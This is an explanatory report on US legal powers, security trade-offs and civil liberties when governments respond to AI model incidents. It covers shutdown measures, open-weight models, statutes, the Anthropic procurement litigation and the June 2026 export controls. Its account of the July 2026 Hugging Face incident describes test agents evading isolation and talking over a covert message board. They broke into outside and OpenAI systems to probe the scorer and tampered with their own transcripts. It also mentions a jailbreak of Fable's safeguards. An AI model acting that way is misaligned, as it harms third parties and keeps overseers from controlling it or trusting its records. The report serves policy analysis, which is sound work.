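# Legal powers, national security and civil liberties in government responses to AI model incidents

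## What choices does a government face when an AI model causes an incident?

An AI model incident is an event in which a model's behaviour, misuse or theft causes serious harm or a credible risk of it. The models that worry governments most come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems. When an incident involves one of these models, officials must decide whether to halt the model, whether to warn other AI companies, and how much to tell the public. Most of the practical experience dates from 2026. In June, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to take two of them offline. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test and broke into another company's systems.

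### Kinds of incident

Misuse means getting a model to help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. This often requires a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Theft means stealing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards.

Loss of control means that a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and operator did not authorise and cannot readily stop. Some writers define it more narrowly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a definition from an international scientific report, under which nobody controls the system and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". That definition suits planning for catastrophes, but it excludes a model that does real damage before its developer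 notices and switches it off.

Finally, someone may discover a weakness before it has hurt anyone. A researcher might report a new jailbreak, or a company might find a flaw in the barriers that isolate its test environment. Officials then have to act on the risk alone. Zaheed Kara argues in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) that mandatory reporting should cover such near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use and after release.

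### Halt, warn, disclose

Each decision affects the others. When a service is publicly halted, customers notice within minutes, and attackers can start guessing at the reason. If the weakness is a jailbreak that also works on rival models, halting one model without warning the other companies may only lead attackers to switch models. A warning lets those companies check their own systems, but each recipient makes a leak more likely. Publishing the details informs attackers as well as defenders whom no private warning would reach.

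One option is to tell whoever can repair the fault, wait for the repair, and then publish. OpenAI did roughly this in July 2026 with flaws that its models had found in software from another company, JFrog. It reported one flaw privately on 6 July. In its first public statement, on 21 July, it mentioned a further flaw without naming the product, which it named a week later. This approach works less well when an attack is under way and the victim needs to know immediately.

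### How to stop a model, and how far

Most people use hosted frontier models. The weights sit on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send requests without holding a copy. Three parties can interrupt this access. The developer decides who may send requests and which version answers them. The cloud host, which rents out the machines, can suspend them. The data centre operator can cut the building's power or network connection. One company may hold two or all three of these powers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also distinguishes AI companies, which can revoke access to a model, from compute providers, which can withdraw the hardware that a runaway model would need to spread. British MPs have proposed an amendment that would let ministers close data centres in an AI emergency, as described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose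 ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

Of those who could shut off a model, the developer can do so most precisely. A cloud host can see which customer rents a machine but may know little about what any one user is asking the model to do. A data-centre operator who cuts the power also shuts down the servers of every unrelated business in the building.

A halt can be partial. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) groups the options into limits on who can use a model, how often they can access it, what it can do and what it can be used for, with full shutdown as the last resort. The table also includes returning to an earlier version, which appears in a US bill, and cutting a site's network or power, which Gruetzemacher discusses.

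| Measure | What stops | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | One user's or group's access | Developer |
| Throttle | Part of the traffic: everyone gets fewer or slower answers | Developer, or cloud host by withdrawing machines |
| Disable a capability | One function, such as answers on a dangerous subject | Developer |
| Bar a use | Work in a named field, such as high-stakes decisions | Developer, through its terms |
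| Return to an earlier version | The current version only | Developer |
| Shut the model down | All use of the model | Developer or cloud host |
| Cut network or power | Everything on the site | Data-centre operator |

The same paper describes a hypothetical response from the middle of the range. A company raises the number of requests that users may send each hour. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and journalists then find a political group using them to destabilise a small country. The company keeps the model online but restores the old limit for everybody except customers it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services, and informs the authorities. The plan depends on the company having drawn up its list of exempt customers beforehand.

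Without such preparation, a narrow order can cut off access for everyone. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from the two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every customer until 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (2026).

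The most extreme responses would themselves be disasters. Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response includes shutting down power and industrial production, and he accepts that losing power could cut off life-support equipment. He adds that a shutdown only contains the problem, because if a hostile system has left dormant copies on other machines, the threat returns once power is restored. His framework is preliminary and deals with events that have no precedent.

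### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Every measure in the table depends on someone controlling users' access to the model's weights. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, because each person who downloads the weights has a complete working copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do (monitor use, limit rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, discontinue the model) and points out that the developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

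Recalling a widely downloaded open-weight model is hopeless. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month, and it counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Repairing an open-weight model is nearly as hard. A host can push a fix to all its users at once, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install an update.

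Officials could still ask the websites that distribute a model to take it down, which would slow new downloads but not affect existing copies. They could also go to the data centres where people run the model, but these are hard to find because there is no central point from which to monitor its use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes partial aids, such as hidden fingerprints for tracing a modified copy to its source, but says they do not fully solve the problem. Stolen weights pose the same problem, because the thief's copy will keep running even if the developer switches off its own service.

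### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

That July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that carry out a task on their own using software tools. To see their full ability, it switched off the safeguards used in its public products. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text. Some of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

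OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. But they found a way to leave messages in a software service they all shared, and then used unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets, with the help of login credentials that users had left exposed online. They obtained internal credentials, a limited amount of private data and four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, played a smaller part.

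Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its partly AI-driven monitoring flagged. Its staff shut the attackers out and reported the matter to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system and admitted that the company did not know whose model was behind it. The company's investigators had tried to analyse the attack logs with hosted frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests full of attack code, so the investigators used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

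OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The next day the company linked the activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face. It went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out. During those five days, an official who wanted to halt the attacking model would not have known which company to contact. The delay mattered because the agents were still active. From 13 to 19 July they attacked OpenAI's own network, eventually gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters.

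OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity brought down the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials, fixed the problems it had found and, on 7 July, restarted its cyber evaluations. The agents were reaching the internet again the next day. The people leading the July response had not understood the significance of the message board.

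OpenAI itself eventually stopped the evaluation runs. It then deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it, according to its 28 July update (OpenAI, 2026). Suspending customer accounts would have achieved nothing, since the model had no customers. OpenAI has since reversed the presumption that failed in June, so responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

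The public learned what had happened in stages, starting with a preliminary statement on 21 July. Three days later Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, was among those asking for "far more details", according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). An update on 28 July added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and the full technical report followed on 26 August. Officials also responded early. A White House adviser said that the administration was monitoring the situation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026), and two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, whose emergency power would not cover events during structured testing.

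On the same day in August METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a review carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. It also corrects OpenAI's first account of the motive, given in July, which described models going to extreme lengths to obtain test solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got there, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their marks. The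 agents had also tampered, on a small scale, with about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, which makes it harder to reconstruct an incident from a model's own logs.

METR's review is the best outside evidence on the case, but it is narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and their review did not cover the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the company's handling of the affair. The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that, except where its text notes otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. METR received free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment.

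Whether this incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. Nobody at OpenAI authorised the attack, and nobody stopped it for days because the responsible people did not know about it. Once they knew, they could end the runs. The incident probably does not meet Gruetzemacher's stricter test, and OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot".

### Four constraints

An official responding to an incident will need a legal power, because without one the government can only ask the company to act, and the company may refuse. One reason not to halt the model is that people who use it for ordinary work would lose access and may have no replacement. Security can be a reason for either sharing or withholding technical details, because the same detail can help a defender fix a vulnerability and an attacker find it. Rights to free speech, fair procedure and privacy limit what the government may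 stop, what it may demand from a company and what it may do with users' data.

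## Which existing US laws could be used to stop a model?

Congress has not given federal officials a general power to shut down an AI model. An official who wants to stop one has to use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as wartime production, sanctions, consumer fraud or military purchasing. Most of these powers work best when the threat comes from abroad or the government is the customer, and worst against an American company that serves American users.

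### The President needs a source of authority

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from interrupting weapons production. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black's majority opinion held that the power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power.

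Lawyers now rely more on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts a President's actions by what Congress has done. A President has the most power when Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. If Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on the circumstances. If he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers the Constitution gives to him alone. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize private property, and Truman had not followed them.

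A halt ordered without any statute would probably fall in the "zone of twilight", where executive authority is uncertain because Congress has neither granted the power nor refused it. The AI Kill Switch Act is only a bill, so it doesn't settle the question, but a company's lawyers would cite it as evidence that officials lack the power today. Officials would therefore be in a weak legal position and would first need to find a statute that authorizes the halt.

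### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President direct private industry for the "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly broadened. He does not have to declare an emergency first. The government can issue a priority order to make a company put one contract ahead of its other work, or an allocation order to control who gets scarce materials, services or facilities. A company that wilfully refuses either order commits a crime.

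Officials could try to stop a model with priority or allocation orders under the Defense Production Act, although neither is itself an order to stop one. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the government could allocate chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements, or order companies that don't meet them to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models. In a crisis, it could also claim cloud computing capacity for itself, which might leave a model with too few machines to run on. The memorandum describes using these powers for licensing as "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. No administration has issued an allocation order since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to get masks and ventilators made sooner, not to restrict anyone's production.

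Section 705 of the act also lets the government gather information. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used it to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and their safety test results. Some Republican politicians and industry groups objected that the act is about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI finds that argument legally dubious, but concedes that the order was unusual because it required reports indefinitely, whereas earlier section 705 surveys had covered an industry at one point in time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials could use section 705 again to learn who holds a model's weights and what the model can do, but not to order anyone to switch it off.

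Under section 708, companies can make voluntary agreements with the President's approval and gain a defence against antitrust claims. Developers could use this to agree on a joint pause, but the agreement would not bind a developer that refused to take part.

Congress last renewed the act in 2019, and that renewal expired in September 2025, so a priority order issued now depends on a further renewal. The Pentagon still treated the act as usable in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it to make Anthropic supply its model without restrictions. That demand is much closer to the act's ordinary use than an order to halt a model would be.

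### IEEPA and the foreign-element requirement

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The President may then regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". All this can be done in a day, and the order binds everyone under American jurisdiction.

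A President could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop a US company from serving particular foreign customers, or to keep a foreign company's model out of the US market. The Institute for Law & AI suggests the act could also be used to require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. The act requires a declared national emergency, but officials might be able to rely on the one President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that emergency to justify identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies.

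IEEPA does not cover personal communications or "informational materials", such as publications, films and news feeds. In 2020, judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on the exemption for informational materials, known as the Berman Amendment, when they blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A chatbot's answers are mostly text, so they seem at least as likely as short videos to qualify for the exemption. Model weights are harder to classify, because no person can read them. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that IEEPA would have been an "even shakier" basis for the June 2026 order against Anthropic than the export-control rules that the Commerce Department used. However, it notes in the government's favour that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

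The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026) makes broad readings of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act riskier. Six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The decision does not affect ordinary prohibitions, because the statute also uses the word "prohibit". A President can still bar an American company from selling a model to a sanctioned foreign buyer.

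The harder case would be an order to shut down a whole domestic service because some of its customers or shareholders are foreign. The government could point to the very broad words "any interest". The company could cite Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that, under the major questions doctrine, extraordinary powers need clear authorisation from Congress, even under an emergency statute. But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part, so it does not bind lower courts. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text. The company could therefore cite six votes against finding a large, unlisted power in a general verb, but only three for requiring clear authorisation for every drastic use of the act.

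Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the major questions doctrine to matter a great deal. They argue that agencies will need new legislation before they can require approval for model releases. They are less sure this holds in a true emergency, when existing emergency powers might be enough.

The tariff litigation also shows how long a legally doubtful order can last. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided the case. An unlawful order to stop a model could likewise remain in force after the incident that prompted it is over.

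### Commerce's rules on foreign technology

In 2019 President Trump used IEEPA to declare an emergency over foreign technology in American supply chains. Under the resulting rules, the Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in technology from a company under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia. In June 2024 the department used this power to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling or updating its software in the United States. The ban on new sales took effect a month later, and the ban on updates about two months after that.

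A similar order could remove a Chinese company's hosted model from the American market. The procedure is slow for an emergency, because the department normally issues an initial finding and gives the company 30 days to respond. Such an order is also of little use against an American developer because, as the Harvard Law Review points out, the 2019 order targets technology coming into the country, and officials must first identify a foreign adversary.

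### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) comes closest to a direct shutdown power. The President may close or take over radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation after proclaiming a war or national emergency. A separate paragraph covers "wire communication", which might include internet networks, but it requires a state or threat of war.

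The argument for applying the radio paragraph to AI is that computers and servers emit radiation in the listed frequencies. But the statute also requires that a device be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress was thinking of radio signals that could guide enemy aircraft. The Institute for Law & AI says the definition could arguably include most of the computers used for AI, but it doubts that courts would agree and calls such a use "completely unprecedented". The President could act within hours, but he would then have to persuade a judge that AI hardware meets the navigational-aid requirement, and the 2026 tariff decision has not made that easier.

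### Federal Trade Commission injunctions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an American company even when there is no emergency or foreign connection. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if the benefits do not outweigh the injury. The FTC can therefore act before anyone is hurt. It can also pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive people, which might cover a developer whose model is obviously useful to fraudsters.

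To stop a practice quickly, the FTC asks a federal judge for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The judge considers how likely the agency is to win and whether an injunction would serve the public. In clear fraud cases, getting an order can take only days. A case about the safety of a frontier model would probably take longer, since both sides would bring technical experts.

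The FTC has already stopped some uses of AI. In December 2023 it reached a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. Other settlements have required companies to delete models built with unlawfully collected data. These cases are useful precedents for the remedy, but because the companies settled, they are little guide to how a judge would rule if a developer challenged it in court.

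For a frontier model, the main obstacle is weighing harm against benefits. A model that helps one criminal gang may also help millions of people with ordinary work, so the FTC would have to show that the harm outweighs this benefit or seek an order against only the dangerous function. The Institute for Law & AI reports the view that section 5 is an "awkward tool" for national-security problems such as weapons development. Even so, the FTC is investigating OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, according to reports cited by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

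### CISA's directives

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue an emergency directive when it knows of, or reasonably suspects, a serious threat to federal computer systems. In December 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' network-management software, CISA used one to tell agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately.

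CISA could direct civilian federal agencies to stop using a dangerous AI model, but its directives don't cover military or intelligence systems. The developer could also keep serving everyone else. Private companies often follow CISA's advice, so a directive might persuade some of them to stop using the model too.

### Warrants and remote operations

A judge can issue a warrant to search for and seize evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. The judge hears only from the government, which must show probable cause, and the owner can ask for the property back afterwards. Investigators can get a warrant within hours.

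Since December 2016, federal rules have also let one judge authorise remote searches of computers in many places. This applies when someone has used technology to hide where the computers are, or when hackers have damaged machines in five or more judicial districts. In 2021, the FBI used a remote warrant to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers whose owners had not removed them. The Justice Department went further in 2011 against Coreflood, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). With a court's permission, it replaced the criminals' control servers with its own, which sent the infected machines a command to stop running the malware.

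These operations are the best precedent for dealing with stolen weights, or with copies of a model that have spread to other people's machines. Officials would still need to find the copies and have a technical way to disable them without damaging the host computers.

A warrant is less suitable for a model on its developer's own servers. Investigators can seize the machines or data it describes, but it does not forbid the company from starting another copy elsewhere. Seizing shared cloud servers would also interrupt service for unrelated customers. It may also be unclear whether anybody has committed a crime, because the main federal hacking law requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI had asked them to or knew what they were doing, so investigators might have struggled to identify an offence. A developer that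 kept running a model after learning about such attacks would be more exposed to prosecution.

### Exclusion from federal contracts: the Anthropic designation

The government needs little legal authority to stop buying a product, but it needs more to force its contractors to stop using it. In 2026 the administration tried to do both to Anthropic, and the resulting lawsuits have tested the limits of this power more thoroughly than those of any other power on this list.

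US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, under terms that restricted what the Pentagon could do with it. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act.

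Anthropic refused. On 27 February the President told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Some agencies cut off access that day, but the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to do so.

Formal letters followed on 4 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the Pentagon's national-security systems and defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), refers to the risk from "any person". *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company must challenge a FASCSA order directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal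 appeals court in Washington, and has 60 days to file. Anthropic therefore challenged the FASCSA order there and the rest in a trial court in California.

The early rulings differed. On 26 March the California judge temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation. The government's appeal reached the Ninth Circuit a week later, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the FASCSA order, although it accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

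Anthropic won the California case on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a supplier who argues openly over contract terms is not an adversary. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. The Pentagon had also skipped legally required steps. It had not explained to Congress which milder measures it had considered, and Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, had provided the risk assessment instead of the department's intelligence chief. The judge also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure.

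The government's behaviour weakened its claim of danger. On 4 March, the day the letters arrived, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract to say "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but backed away from this in court. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down the copies on the department's national-security systems, so only the department and its contractors can stop them.

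On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA order by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on the words "any person". It reasoned that a supplier can be a risk under that statute without intending harm, and that Anthropic's way of training Claude could limit military operations even if the company never touched the model again. The majority treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless. It also found that the order was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy.

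The two courts read the same events differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude once refusing to answer researchers at one agency, and on Anthropic's alleged objection to a military operation. The California judge found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a question about the operation, and the chief executive had then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The California account of these facts is more detailed and more convincing, but the D.C. Circuit was deciding whether the Secretary's worry about an uncooperative model was reasonable, which is an easier question. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson,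 would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too.

For now, the section 3252 designation is blocked and the FASCSA order is in force. Contractors must remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national-security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive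 panel rulings since 2018.

If the ruling survives, the Pentagon can stop using a model after an incident, and make its contractors do the same, without proving that the developer meant any harm. Ordinary customers would be unaffected, as they were during the dispute, when Anthropic kept selling Claude to the public.

### How the 2024 ranking has aged

In a memorandum, the Institute for Law & AI ranked existing powers by how useful they were likely to be in helping officials track and license AI hardware and models. It put the Defense Production Act first, followed by export controls, emergency powers (IEEPA, then section 706), conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer-protection powers. Foreign-investment review and several narrower laws ranked lower. Because the ranking was about tracking and licensing, a high place does not mean that a law is good for stopping a model in an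 emergency. The Institute did not rank warrants or CISA's directives.

The memorandum's ranking of these laws now looks different, even for its original purpose. The DPA ranked first because of a reporting scheme that no longer exists. The tariff ruling removed some of IEEPA's potential reach. Export controls have become more important. The memorandum predicted new uses of them soon, and the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took two models offline. The memorandum also discussed adding safety conditions to government contracts. The administration has used its purchasing power far more aggressively than that, punishing a company for insisting on safety conditions of its own.

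Emil Michael, now vice chair of the White House's new task force on AI, claims that the executive has many tools and would probably use export controls again on a company that does not cooperate. The Cato Institute objects that officials can punish a company without publishing their reasons, which leaves the company no way to challenge them in court. The Anthropic litigation suggests that this objection is overstated, since Anthropic did get into court and won half its case. But a final judgment took almost six months, and an AI model incident may be over in days.

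| Power | Trigger | Who must do what | Speed | Court review | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority or allocation order | National defence need | US companies must put chosen work first or give up resources | Days | Afterwards | Directs production; does not plainly allow a halt |
| IEEPA | Foreign threat and declared emergency | Anyone under US jurisdiction must stop dealings with a foreign interest | Hours to days | Afterwards | Domestic use; informational materials |
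| Commerce supply-chain rules | Risk from a foreign adversary's technology | Suppliers and buyers must stop the transaction | Months | Afterwards | US developers |
| Section 706 | Proclaimed war or emergency | Owners must close or hand over stations and devices | Hours | Afterwards | May not cover computers at all |
| FTC injunction | Unfair or deceptive practice | The company must stop the practice | Days to months | Judge decides first | Must outweigh the model's benefits |
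| CISA directive | Threat to federal systems | Civilian agencies must disconnect | Hours | Rarely an issue | Everyone outside those agencies |
| Warrant | Probable cause of a crime | Agents may seize or remotely access named property | Hours to days | Judge approves first; owner can object later | No ban on running another copy |
| Contract exclusion | Supply-chain risk | Agencies and contractors must stop using the product in covered work | Days to months | Afterwards | Private customers |

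### A developer that refuses to stop

Suppose an American developer runs its model on servers in Virginia. Copies of the model keep breaking into American hospitals' computers. Officials show the developer their evidence, but it disputes their account and refuses to switch the model off. All the developer's customers are American, and no federal agency or contractor uses the model.

Most of the powers in the table do not apply. Without a foreign threat or a foreign interest, the government can use neither IEEPA nor the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules. CISA has no agency to direct, and the government has no contract to cancel. The government could use a priority order to demand computing time from the company, but a judge might well see this as an indirect way to stop the model. Using Section 706 would require an emergency proclamation and a broad reading of a law about radio.

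The remaining option is the courts, where the FTC could argue that running the model is an unfair practice because patients suffer serious harm they can do nothing to avoid. The case is fairly strong on injury, and the agency could strengthen it by asking the judge to block only the model's ability to act on outside computers. An injunction would also help with the cloud host, because under the federal rules it binds anyone who knows about it and acts together with the company. A host that knowingly helped keep the model running would risk contempt of court.

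The Justice Department could apply for a warrant at the same time. The developer's refusal to act on the evidence makes it easier to argue that the company is knowingly causing the damage, though a sincere dispute about whether its model is responsible would be a defence. With a warrant, agents could seize the servers, but they would also need to find any backup copies before the company used one to restart the model.

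If some of the users were abroad, officials could also use export controls to cut them off, and a developer that could not tell them apart from Americans might have to shut down the whole service, as Anthropic did in June. If the company had large Pentagon contracts, the threat of losing them might change its mind.

No court has yet ordered a frontier developer to switch off a model under any of these laws, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess. A judge who saw patients in immediate danger could sign a temporary order the same day. If that were too slow, the President might send federal agents to cut the power and claim a constitutional duty to protect the country from attack. *Youngstown* does not rule out every such claim, but the Supreme Court ruled against Truman in that case even though he was fighting a war and argued that lives depended on his order.

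## What happened when the US government used export controls on Anthropic's models?

Export controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied them to two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for every customer that evening. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. It had never used export controls to control access to an AI model until then. Lawyers still disagree about whether it had the legal power to do so, because the dispute ended before a court could rule.

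### From release to shutdown

Anthropic considered its Mythos models too good at hacking for general release. Since April it had offered them only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June it gave Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable's protections included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

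Some officials already distrusted Anthropic for reasons beyond its fight with the Pentagon. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Glasswing, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

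Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was also worried about other companies' models. Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon gave this account of the calls. Amazon says it does not discuss such conversations. Anthropic has since confirmed that the jailbreak report came from Amazon.

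On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things without a jailbreak, but this did not persuade the officials. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

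### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The requirement included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to the person's home country.

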